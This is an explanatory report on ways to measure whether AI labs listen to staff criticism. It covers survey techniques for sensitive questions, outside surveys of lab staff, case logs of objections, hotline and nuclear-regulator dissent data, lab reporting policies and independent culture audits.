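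People also want to look good, even to themselves. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) measured this with about 6,150 online workers, who each played one of two dice games. In one game, participants silently predicted a roll, rolled a die on the screen and won $2 if they reported a correct prediction. One in six should have won by luck, and the researchers estimated from the excess wins that about a quarter had cheated. When asked directly in an anonymous questionnaire, only 10% of the cheaters admitted it, although nobody could have caught them and they had no career at stake. An engineer who kept quiet about a failed safety test may be just as reluctant to admit it.

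Finally, those with the most to report may have resigned already, and no way of protecting answers brings them back into the sample.

### Anonymous and identified answers

Few studies have directly tested what happens when respondents are harder to identify. Boudreau and colleagues did so by phone, asking 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer about threats and harassment by supervisors. For a random part of the sample, the interviewers did not record the worker's team or supervisor. This had no significant effect on how many workers reported harassment. The workers may have thought that anyone with their phone number could identify them anyway.

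Höglinger and Jann describe an earlier study by Kreuter and colleagues, who asked university alumni about poor grades and checked the answers against the university's records. Alumni falsely denied poor grades most often when a human interviewer asked, but they also did so frequently in an automated call and in an online form. Anonymity seems to reduce false denials somewhat, but many remain.

In some situations it may even make answers worse. In Höglinger and Jann's other dice game, participants knew the software could record each roll, so someone could check their claims. Only 5% cheated, and about 70% of those cheaters admitted it when asked directly, compared with 10% in the untraceable game. The 70% figure comes from roughly 20 people, who may have been unusually frank or careless. But it suggests that questions whose answers somebody could verify in principle, such as whether a written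 reply to an objection exists, could be useful.

Open letters give a rough idea of how many lab employees want to keep their names out of criticism, since signers can often choose. In July 2026, staff at several labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Of the 1,134 signatories on a copy of the list posted online by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 (24%) were anonymous. Signing carried little risk, because Anthropic's chief executive signed too and OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that more than 450 employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their own leaders to keep refusing certain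 military uses of their models, and about half withheld their names. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*, described a letter that attacked the signers' own employer, and all of its more than 1,000 signers were unnamed.

More signers stayed anonymous on letters that criticised their employer more directly. The organisers may have had different rules about names, and people who sign letters are not typical employees. Still, a lab that asks staff for their names in a survey about its strategy should expect many critics to soften their answers or skip the survey.

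### Randomised response

A survey can protect people even if somebody reads their individual answers. Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, does this by letting chance determine some of the answers. For example, a survey might ask, "Have you kept quiet about a serious concern because you feared the consequences?" Each respondent tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they say yes whatever the truth is. A manager who sees a yes cannot tell whether the respondent was answering the question or said yes because the coin landed on tails.

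The analyst can still recover the overall share. If π is the true share and λ is the share of yes answers, then

λ = ½ + ½π, and so π = 2λ − 1

If 65% of 400 respondents say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 30%. Of the 260 who say yes, about 200 do so because their coin landed tails. The other 60 come from the 200 who answered truthfully, and 60 out of 200 is 30%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. Because the formula doubles λ, it also doubles the error in λ. The 95% margin is 2 × 1.96 × √[0.65 × 0.35 / 400], or about 9 points, compared with 4.5 points for a direct question to the same 400 people. The coin makes 400 answers about as informative as 92 direct ones. Surveying everyone doesn't eliminate the error. If a lab had 400 employees and all of them replied, a direct question would have no sampling error, but the coin tosses alone would still leave a margin of about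 8 points.

A yes also reveals something about the person who gives it. In the example, 30% of all staff have kept quiet, but the share among those who say yes is 0.30 / 0.65, or 46%. A no is safe because only someone with nothing to admit should give it, so cautious employees who get tails will be tempted to say no instead of yes. If 40 of the 200 would do this, λ falls to 55% and the estimate falls from 30% to 10%. If 70 would, the estimate is −5%.

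### List experiments

In a list experiment, staff report how many statements on a list apply to them, without saying which ones. The researcher randomly splits them into two groups. One group gets four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years". The other gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept quiet about a serious concern because I feared the consequences". If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, the difference of 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, so it applies to about 30% of staff.

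The margin of error is even larger here because the harmless statements add variation. With 300 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, it is 1.96 × √(1/300 + 1/300) = 0.16, or 16 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 46%. Choosing harmless statements that give most people a similar count would reduce the margin, and a standard deviation of 0.5 would halve it. The choice also affects privacy, because anyone who reports a count of five out of five has admitted to the sensitive statement.

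According to Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), list experiments may give less biased results than direct questions, but more variable ones. For 600 respondents and a true share of 30%, a list experiment has a smaller typical error than a direct question only if evasive answers shift the direct result by more than about 8 points. For randomised response with 400 respondents, the threshold is about 4 points, provided that everyone answers as the coin flip instructs.

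### Validation against known facts

Researchers can test these methods where they know the truth from another source. In 2016, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro compared survey estimates with the official result of a 2011 Mississippi referendum on abortion. According to a summary by PoliSciData, direct questions gave the least accurate estimates, and randomised response was among the least biased methods. This is encouraging, but the respondents were voters contacted once by a stranger. They had no employer who might see their answers, and no reason to learn over repeated surveys which answer was safest.

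An estimate of the overall share of guilty people can also be accurate only because errors cancel out, with some guilty people denying what they did and some innocent people admitting to it by mistake. Höglinger and Jann could measure these errors separately because they knew who had cheated in one game and could estimate cheating in the other. Randomised response with forced answers got no more cheaters to confess than direct questions did. For the game with recorded rolls, it gave a slightly negative cheating rate, so many people must have ignored the instructions.

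They also tested the crosswise model, a newer variant in which nobody has to give a false answer. Respondents see a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and report only whether their two answers are the same. In the game with private predictions, the crosswise model got nearly 30% of cheaters to admit it, about three times as many as direct questions did. But it also counted about 11% of honest players as cheaters in that game, and about 12% in the other.

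Careless respondents alone could cause errors of this size. Someone who picks "same" or "different" at random counts, on average, as half a confession, so if a fifth of the staff did this at a lab where nobody had kept quiet, the survey would estimate that 10% had. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that researchers consider the method more prone to random answering than other designs, and adds a way to adjust for it.

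*Nothing but the truth?* (Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch, 2021) is more favourable to the crosswise model. The researchers told some of their 1,946 student respondents to make themselves look good. This badly distorted answers to a direct question about behaviour in traffic, but did not affect the crosswise estimates. The result is useful for labs, where many people will want to make themselves or their employer look good. The crosswise model also gave higher estimates, but this is weaker evidence in its favour. The researchers assumed that higher estimates were more valid, and the dice games showed that they can result from more false confessions.

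### Letting the survey tool add the noise

Boudreau and colleagues argue that randomised response and list experiments are both unsuited to repeated use inside an organisation, because the protection depends on how each respondent chooses to answer. In randomised response, employees who worry about retaliation say no even when a coin flip tells them to say yes. As more of them do so, a larger share of the yes answers comes from people with something to report, which makes answering yes riskier and discourages others from doing it. In a list experiment, managers can speed this up by telling staff to agree with the smallest plausible number of statements.

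Their alternative, called hard garbling, doesn't require respondents to flip a coin. Everyone answers directly, but the survey software changes a fixed share of the no answers to yes. In the garment factories, it set two in every ten reports to yes in advance, whatever the worker said. Compared with direct questions, this raised reports of threats by 45%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of physical harassment by 290%. The two harassment figures each started from under 2% of workers, so these increases amount to only a few percentage points. After removing the added answers, the researchers estimated that 7.7% of workers reported sexual harassment and 5.7% reported physical harassment.

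If the software changes a share g of the no answers to yes, and r is the recorded share of yes answers, the true share of yes answers is (r − g) / (1 − g). For example, if g is 20% and r is 44%, the true share is 0.24 / 0.80 = 30%.

Changing 20% of the answers hides respondents less well when the problem is more common. If 5% of staff have suffered for criticising a decision, only about a fifth of the recorded yes answers are genuine. If 30% have kept quiet about a concern, about two thirds of the yes answers are genuine, so a lab would have to change more than 20% of the answers and accept a larger margin of error.

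Hard garbling requires staff to believe that the software does what the surveyor promised, because they can see their own coin toss but not what the software does. Boudreau and colleagues think this works where an outside party has had time to earn a reputation with respondents. They also assumed that nobody falsely reports harassment, which seems reasonable where reporting carries a stigma but is less safe at a lab where some staff badly want a particular executive to lose an argument. Questioning AI researchers about dissent is also very different from questioning garment workers about harassment, so nobody should expect increases of the same size.

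### A lab of a few hundred people

A lab with 300 employees and a 60% response rate gets 180 answers. The margins of error below assume that the true share is 30%, that everyone follows the instructions and, for the list experiment, that the standard deviation is 1. For simplicity, they leave out the correction for a small workforce.

| Method | 600 replies | 400 replies | 180 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
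| Direct question | ±4 points | ±4.5 points | ±7 points |
| Hard garbling, 20% of no answers changed | ±5 points | ±6 points | ±9 points |
| Randomised response with a coin | ±8 points | ±9 points | ±14 points |
| List experiment, two equal groups | ±16 points | ±20 points | ±29 points |

At 180 replies, a list experiment is close to useless, and randomised response can show little more than whether a problem is rare or common. Comparing two years is harder still, because both surveys have errors. With the coin, the share who kept quiet would have to change by about 20 percentage points before the lab could be confident that the change was real. None of these methods can produce a usable result for a team of safety evaluators. A small lab would do better to ask most questions directly, through someone staff trust, and keep hard garbling for the one or two they are most afraid to answer.

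### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

Outsiders can also survey lab staff without the lab's help. The most relevant attempt is AIWI's 2026 survey, developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says the survey covers awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and channels for disclosure. Together these subjects relate to all four conditions for valuing criticism, though "how concerns are evaluated" could cover anything from an acknowledgement to a changed decision.

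AIWI's survey has a five-minute core part and a ten-minute extended part. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. AIWI says it records no IP addresses, uses no cookies, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. It urges people on a work device or an insecure network to switch, and provides a code to scan with a phone.

An anonymous survey that anyone can open also has to keep out impostors. AIWI relies on four checks:

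- it recruits through routes that give it a first indication of who is responding;
- it monitors how people complete the survey and looks for inconsistent navigation;
- it includes trivial questions that only someone inside these organisations should be able to answer;
- it removes contradictory answers that suggest bad faith.

These checks should stop most pranksters, but a manager who wants the company to look good would pass all of them, and someone who had recently left might too. The checks also appear to conflict with the promises of privacy. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors metadata on survey completion. AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing identifying, but a worried employee will notice the discrepancy. The organisers of the Google and OpenAI letter instead verified every signer as a current employee and let half of them stay anonymous to the public.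 That gives stronger proof, but signers have to trust the organisers with their identity.

AIWI does not compare or rank companies, so it tells respondents that they can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This gives them less reason to protect the share price and probably makes their answers more truthful, but a recruit choosing between two labs will learn nothing about either. AIWI has promised a report, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026.

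### Who replies and who asks

When a survey is voluntary, the share of respondents who complain may depend on who chose to reply. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees have kept quiet about a serious concern. If 20% of them answer a survey about speaking up, and 5% of their colleagues do, there will be 60 replies from the first group and 35 from the second. About 63% of respondents will have kept quiet, compared with 30% of all staff. The invitation can make this bias worse. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent organisation, used a post to invite junior staff at AI safety organisations to take a survey on self-censorship. The post argued that silence was probably a significant bottleneck in their field, so readers who agreed had more reason to take part.

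*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity or vesting (40%). But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about an inflated benchmark score would count. "AI workers" is also a far wider group than employees of the leading labs. The poll therefore gives no reliable estimate of how many lab employees keep quiet about safety, though it does show which fears are worth asking about.

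An employer can avoid most self-selection because it has a list of its staff, can invite all of them and knows how many did not reply. But it also owns their email accounts and laptops, and sets their pay. Its executives may see no reason to pay an outsider to run the survey. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* described a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at large companies, in which 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

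A contractor is the best choice for most labs because it can use the same staff list and withhold the raw answers from the employer. Its weakness is that the lab pays it and can decline to renew the contract. Staff should be able to read the terms that forbid the lab to request individual answers, and the lab's legal department should have no access to those answers. Transformer criticised OpenAI's whistleblowing channels for running through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. An outside group such as AIWI isn't paid by the lab, but it cannot reach all staff or calculate a response rate.

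A lab could measure how much answers depend on who runs the survey by randomly assigning half of its staff to receive it from the lab's personnel department and the other half to receive the same questions from an independent body. If 20% of 300 respondents in the first group admit keeping quiet and 32% of 300 in the second do, the gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Part of the gap might come from different people replying to each invitation, but a large gap would be a reason to distrust the lab's own surveys.

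### Former staff

Former employees have no manager to fear, and some of them would have lowered the scores in a survey of current staff if they had stayed. A surveyor could invite everyone who left in the past two years and ask about specific events rather than overall impressions. The surveyor could publish the results separately, because former employees are too few to change a company-wide score much.

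Former staff can still have reasons to stay silent. Many own shares, need references or work for a competitor that might hire their old boss. Some have signed non-disparagement clauses, so a lab that wants honest answers has to waive these in writing for the survey, not just say that it doesn't plan to enforce them. Former staff can also be too critical. Someone the lab dismissed may describe an ordinary disagreement as retaliation, and people's memories of a dispute become more fixed over time. The surveyor should therefore record whether each person resigned or was dismissed, and how long ago.

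The lab needs to help here as well, because only it has a full list of former staff. An outsider who searches professional networks will miss people who left the industry, perhaps including those who fared worst.

Former staff can also show how truthful the earlier surveys were. Suppose a contractor has the last survey answers of 100 people who left a lab, 20 of whom said they feared retaliation. Six months after they leave, the contractor asks them, with their consent, what they feared when they gave those answers, and 35 say retaliation. Resentment may explain some of the extra 15. But if the gap is much larger at one lab than at another that uses the same contractor and questions, staff at the first lab were probably hiding more while they worked there.

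## Internal records of how criticism was handled

Internal records of an objection show what people did about it. Unlike a survey, they don't rely on staff remembering events months later or being willing to speak openly about their employer. But they exist only if someone wrote the objection down, and the lab controls who can read them.

### One objection from start to finish

Suppose a model is due for release on 12 March, and a safety evaluator believes that a test it passed was flawed. She files an objection on 2 March, and on 4 March it reaches the executive who can delay the release. He replies on 10 March that she is right about one of her two points. Staff rerun part of the test, and the model comes out on 16 March with tighter limits on who can use it. In the autumn she gets her usual performance rating. The following spring she applies for a promotion and doesn't get it.

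Records of these events are spread across a ticketing system, an inbox, the drafts of a release document and a personnel database. Someone has to link them under one case number to measure how a criticism was handled from start to finish. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants, records most of this process on a single form. In one completed example, three senior project managers, Carlson, Shea and Costa, declined to endorse an assessment because they thought later readers would find it less credible without some clarifying statements. The form holds their reasons, the wording they proposed, their supervisor's view, the agency's answer and tick-boxes for the outcome, but only personnel records can show what happens to critics afterwards.

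| Step | Record | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Case log | Objections per 100 staff per year |
| Received | Date on which someone with authority got it | Share that reached such a person before the decision |
| Answered | Written reply | Share with a reasoned reply, and median time to it |
| Decision changed or not | Drafts and final version | Share that altered the decision |
| Critic's later career | Reviews, promotions, departures | Critics' promotion rate against that of matched colleagues |

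A lab can achieve a 100% response rate to objections by sending every critic a two-line thank-you note. Someone outside the dispute therefore has to read the replies and judge whether they address the critics' reasons.

The median time to an answer usually leaves out objections that were never answered. If executives answer 8 of 20 objections within a week and leave the other 12 open for more than two months, the median for answered objections is under a week. The median wait for all 20 is more than two months. The date of the decision also matters, because the evaluator's eight-day wait was acceptable only because the reply came before the release.

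The share of formally recorded objections that changed a decision depends on which objections become formal. Suppose staff at each of two labs raise 100 objections. At the first lab, managers settle 90 in conversation, changing something in 45 cases, and the 10 that become formal lead to one change. At the second, managers settle 20 in conversation, with two changes, and the 80 that become formal lead to 16. The success rate in the formal records is 10% at the first lab and 20% at the second, but across all objections it is 46% and 18%.

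An analyst can use promotion rates to detect quiet punishment by comparing each critic with colleagues of the same role, level, length of service and past ratings. The ratings must date from before the objection. Otherwise, if a manager punishes a critic with a bad review, the analyst will match her with colleagues who have equally bad reviews and miss the penalty. In one possible example, EPA OIG (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency, found that managers knew of a scientist's differing opinions when they took six personnel actions, one of which was a lower evaluation than the scientist expected. In a related case, the report found that managers who knew of such opinions withheld a promotion. Knowledge and timing show that a manager could have retaliated, but they don't prove the motive.

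Comparing promotion rates gives weak evidence when the numbers are small. If 3 of 20 critics are promoted (15%) and 25 of 100 matched colleagues are (25%), the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of about 18 points, so chance could easily explain it. Equal rates may also hide a penalty, because if only star researchers dare to object, they should be promoted more often than their colleagues. The lab also has to count critics who resigned, or the calculation will leave out those who were treated worst.

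### Why more reports can be good news

The simplest measure in the table, the number of objections, is the hardest to interpret. The classic evidence is Edmondson's (1996) *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which compared drug errors across eight hospital units. She expected to find fewer errors where nurses rated their manager and their unit highly, but she found more. Her explanation was that the rate of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

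The units differed sharply in how managers treated mistakes. According to Harvard Magazine, a nurse in one of the punitive units said she had been made to feel like a two-year-old, while managers in the open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. With only eight units, other differences between them could account for part of the pattern. The arithmetic behind Edmondson's explanation is sound, though:

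recorded errors = errors made × share that comes to light

Suppose one unit makes 50 errors, of which 10% are discovered, and another makes 30, of which 80% are discovered. The first records 5 errors and the second records 24, so the second looks almost five times as dangerous even though it made fewer errors.

In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review of the NRC's procedures, Harrison (2018) concluded that the number of formal objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so doesn't measure how well the procedures work. A survey can help by estimating what share of their serious concerns staff raised. For example, a lab might log 30 objections in a year when staff say they raised 60% of their serious concerns, and 40 the next year, when they say they raised 80%. If the survey is accurate, staff had about 50 serious concerns each year, and the increase in objections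 came from greater willingness to speak.

### Hotline statistics from other industries

Companies that sell hotline software publish the largest datasets on reporting. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, but dividing all reports by all employees gives 3.1 per 100. A lab's reporting rate could therefore look normal or unusually low depending on which figure it is compared with.

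At the median rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would get about 83 reports a year and one with 300 would get about five. With so few expected, the smaller lab could easily get two reports one year and eight the next by chance alone.

The rates also vary with geography and law. NAVEX (2025) found that organisations based in North America received more than twice as many reports as those in Europe or Asia Pacific. According to ASIS International, an earlier edition suggested that European rates rose because an EU directive made many organisations set up internal reporting systems. Even a single provider's figures differ between publications. ASIS International cites a European median of 0.63 reports per 100 employees for 2023, whereas the later NAVEX release gives 0.49 for the same year. Differences in the customers included or the counting method could explain the gap, so a lab that compares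 itself with "the industry" should check both.

Investigators substantiated 44% of reports at the median organisation in 2025, and the median time to close a case rose from 21 to 28 days. Both measures are suited to accusations of misconduct, which make up most hotline reports. An investigator can establish whether somebody falsified an expense claim, but an objection that a safety test is too weak is a judgement, so "unsubstantiated" would be the wrong category for it.

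Investigators substantiated only 16% of retaliation reports. Many of the claims may be mistaken, motives may be hard to prove, or investigators may be reluctant to find against managers. NAVEX warns that a low number of retaliation reports doesn't necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation. Nobody can check whether an anonymous critic later missed a promotion, and Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, found that 56% of its cases were anonymous.

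### The nuclear regulator's formal objections

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) procedures for dissent are a closer model for AI labs than a hotline, because staff use them to dispute technical judgements. An employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of at least three people, one of whom the employee can nominate, then examines the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director. The NRC lets outsiders follow an objection more closely than most organisations do. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a case in which the panel reported on 5 June 2017, the manager decided on 28 June, and the agency published the documents on 21 July.

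Staff rarely use either procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which 24 had been decided and one withdrawn. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten cases a year or fewer across both procedures, among thousands of decisions. The agency says informal discussion resolves most disagreements. This is plausible, but Harrison reports that nobody can measure how many it resolves.

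Fear may explain some of the low use. In the agency's 2015 staff survey, about 15% said they would not be willing to use the procedures, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of all staff thought filing harmed careers, and about half didn't know whether it did.

Accounts from the people who did file varied widely with the procedure and with who was asked. For its 2014 assessment, the NRC contacted the 12 employees who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there, but not those who had left. Nine replied, and all nine said management had heard their views. Seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six said they had received an award. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covered a survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. Of the respondents,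 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. A spokesman replied that one division chief had filed an objection that January and still had his job.

Personnel records at the NRC did not establish whether critics were punished for objecting. An internal study of reprisal, which the agency released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), describes a 2010 audit by the inspector general. The audit confirmed that several critics got lower ratings in the period right after they objected, but could not show that the objections were the cause. The study also estimates that there were about five reports of reprisal in three years, based on answers from several offices and the staff union. No office collected the numbers centrally,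 and several offices could count the same complaint.

The NRC blacked out the study's figures on people who had filed differing professional opinions, to protect their anonymity. Lochbaum obtained the missing page from a confidential source and, in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), worked out from percentages such as 11% and 22% that nine people had answered in 2013. They are probably the same nine who said management had heard them, yet some also reported penalties. In the 2016 survey every result was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent. Utility Dive's report that "all of the responses" from 2016 described exclusion and missed advancement may therefore reflect one person's experience.

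The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) most reliable figures are for how long cases take. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that some cases had gone on for years. By 2026 a non-concurrence typically took 59 business days, and the agency did not always meet its target of 135 for a differing professional opinion. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11–15 business days for non-concurrences and 11–21 for differing professional opinions. Staff now rank each objection by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on the case full time. Two trial cases took 7.5 days on average. Full-time reviewers may well give better answers sooner, but dismissing more objections would also shorten cases.

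Harrison had already run into this limit when he collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and checked them against the agency's tracking data. He could use the data to confirm complaints about delay, but it covered no other subject. People who filed objections worried mainly about whether the procedures led to good decisions, while the managers who ruled on them worried mainly about how long the procedures took. The agency was therefore tracking the managers' main concern but not the critics'. A lab that builds a case log should record the quality of answers from the start.

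### What AI labs' systems could supply

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for limiting catastrophic risks, would generate several of the necessary records. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name, and can choose between at least two recipients. The company promises to investigate reports, document each one and its findings, and update the board every quarter on all of them, including unsubstantiated ones. These records would be enough to count the reports and calculate what share were substantiated and how long each took to reach a finding.

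They cover only breaches of the policy, however, so an employee who thinks a release complies with the policy but is unwise has nothing to report. The review of Anthropic's risk reports is closer to ordinary criticism. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months and asks staff to check the draft for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Their feedback goes to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, who decide whether the assessment is adequate. After the report is approved, the feedback also goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

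The board and the trust can therefore compare what staff criticised with what the final report says. With a list of comments, they could count how many led to a correction and how many got a reply. The policy lets the company use feedback to improve the report, but doesn't require it to do so or to reply to each comment. The company shares the unredacted final report with at least 200 employees, so they can at least check it for themselves.

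OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. The policy covers concerns about AI safety, applicable laws and company policies, and prohibits retaliation. Since April 2024, employees have also been able to report anonymously at any time through an Integrity Line. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't promise to give the board a regular count of concerns or to give critics a reasoned answer.

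Neither document contains figures on use, so an outsider cannot tell how many reports either channel has received, how long answers took, or whether a report ever changed a release. Publishing yearly totals would reveal no technical secrets, though a lab with very few reports would have to combine several years to protect the people who made the reports.

### Measuring listening from existing text

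Most criticism never enters a formal channel, but much of it leaves traces in emails, meeting transcripts and comments on documents. Researchers call such evidence unobtrusive because people produced it as part of their work, not in response to a researcher's question. *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?*, a study of a regulator's culture, analysed the wording and emphasis as well as the facts in 68 documents, including policies, minutes, incident reports, exit interviews and performance reviews.

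The most detailed work on how people respond to warnings uses conversations between pilots and air traffic controllers. Noort and colleagues assembled 172 transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018, and *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* describes how they coded each turn for warnings and responses. They found that poor responses to warnings had preceded crashes, and that training crews to work together improved listening. Every flight in the collection ended in an accident, so we can't tell from the transcripts how often crews heed warnings on ordinary flights. Similarly, we couldn't tell from an analysis of a lab's failed releases how often its staff heed warnings about other releases.

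*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) turned this kind of coding into a standard method. A coder assigns each response to one of six categories: implementing what the speaker asked for, declining it, questioning, elaborating, dismissing, or token listening, in which the listener appears to respond but doesn't engage. Declining can be good listening. After birds struck US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, a controller offered the captain a runway at the airport he had just left. The captain answered that he couldn't reach it and landed in the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

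The researchers had several people code the same transcripts and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Chance-corrected agreement between coders was 0.73 to 0.77, meaning they disagreed about a quarter as much as they would have by chance. That is reliable enough to compare groups of conversations, but not to judge one manager on one reply.

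Even a prompt and relevant reply can be wrong. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) describes Air Canada flight 759, whose crew mistakenly lined up to land on a taxiway holding four aircraft in 2017. The crew asked about lights on what they took to be the runway, and the controller told them that nobody else was on it. This was true of the runway but not of the taxiway ahead of them. The crew accepted the answer, and the controller ordered them to abort the landing only after a pilot on the ground spoke up. A coder who checked only whether the controller had answered would have missed the problem. At a lab, somebody with technical knowledge has to check a sample of answers against the facts.

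A language model could apply the same six categories to far more text than human coders can read. It would first have to find the objections, which are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages contain an objection, and the model catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other messages. It would flag 900 messages that contain an objection and 1,980 that don't, so more than two thirds of the flagged messages would be errors.

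If the model's error rates are known, the analyst can still recover the total. With F as the share of messages flagged, s as the share of real objections caught and f as the share of other messages wrongly flagged, the true share is

(F − f) / (s − f)

Here the estimate is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, which is correct. But if the analyst believes f is 2.5% when it is 2%, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. Staff at one lab may disagree bluntly and staff at another through jokes, so human coders would have to measure the error rates separately at each lab. Flight crews also use standard phrases on recorded channels, while lab staff can argue in a corridor and leave no text.

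### Monitoring may silence critics

Employees who learn that software is searching their messages for criticism may stop writing it down, so the analysis would suppress the dissent it is meant to measure. Staff also have reason to worry that the results will be used for other purposes, since OpenAI reportedly used ChatGPT to trace a leak. Anthropic plans to log all critical development activities once AI can automate AI research, and to have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The plan has a sound security purpose, since a malicious insider could do enormous harm. But the same logs could identify who criticised a release, and employees cannot verify that nobody uses them for that.

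The safest course is to analyse only text that staff wrote for the record, such as formal objections, comments on risk reports and the replies to both, and to exclude private messages. This misses informal criticism but still covers the decisions that matter most. Analysts can also focus on the executives who reply, because the aim is to learn how they listen. A contractor could remove critics' names before coding, report results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, and delete the working files afterwards. The legal, security and personnel departments should have no access to the coded data, and the lab should promise in writing not to use it in discipline or performance reviews.

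Colleagues may recognise who objected to a particular test even without names, so the contractor should not release quotations or case summaries without the critic's consent. A lab that also wants to analyse ordinary work channels could start with teams that volunteer, then compare how much criticism appears in those channels before and after it announces the monitoring. If criticism drops sharply while an anonymous survey shows that staff have as many concerns as before, the monitoring has probably driven criticism elsewhere, and the lab should end the monitoring.

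## Independent audits by interview and observation

A lab controls its own case log and usually its own staff survey, so outsiders have to trust the lab's account of both. In a culture audit, people who don't answer to the lab's managers read the records, talk to staff in private and watch meetings. They compare what they find and report to someone other than the managers they assessed. An audit can cover all four conditions for valuing criticism, but only as far as the lab gives the auditors access.

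### The steps of an audit

Nuclear operators can follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's manual *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016). Pipeline companies in Canada have a shorter guide, the Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance*. Both use the same five sources: documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. The Canadian regulator wants companies to use at least three of them because it considers questionnaires ineffective on their own.

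The IAEA wrote its manual for organisations that assess themselves. The assessment team typically has 8 to 12 people from all levels of the organisation, including at least one specialist in safety culture, and it presents its results to management first. A lab that wants an independent audit could keep most of the steps, but it would have to change who picks the team and who gets its report.

The auditors and the lab first agree on scope and access. The scope should include criticism of strategy as well as of technical work. The access terms should list the records that auditors can demand, such as objections and the replies to them, drafts of release documents, personnel data, and all recent staff surveys.

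Auditors then read documents to learn how the company intends to behave, so they can later check whether staff know the rules and follow them. The IAEA warns that documents written mainly to satisfy outsiders may not reflect how an organisation really thinks. This applies to a lab's published policy on raising concerns, so auditors will often learn more from minutes and drafts.

Auditors need to choose interviewees carefully. *Leeds Building Society*, a case study by the FRC, the UK regulator of auditors and company reporting, describes an internal culture audit at a British lender. The auditors interviewed about 200 people, or 15% of the staff, from every grade, department and location. A representative sample like this suits questions about the whole company, but it can miss a problem in a small group.

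Suppose that a lab has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are safety evaluators, and that five of the evaluators have lost assignments after criticising a release. If auditors interview 60 people chosen at random from the whole company, the chance that they meet at least one of the five is about 27%. If they reserve 30 of those interviews for evaluators, also chosen at random, the chance rises to 99.3%. Evaluators are then overrepresented, so the auditors have to reweight the answers before using them to describe the whole company.

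The IAEA recommends two kinds of interview. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks general questions about chosen topics, such as how the organisation makes safety decisions. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks a few open questions and lets the interviewee lead the conversation, which can show what people care about and what they avoid. In both, staff may hold back if they think the interviewer represents management.

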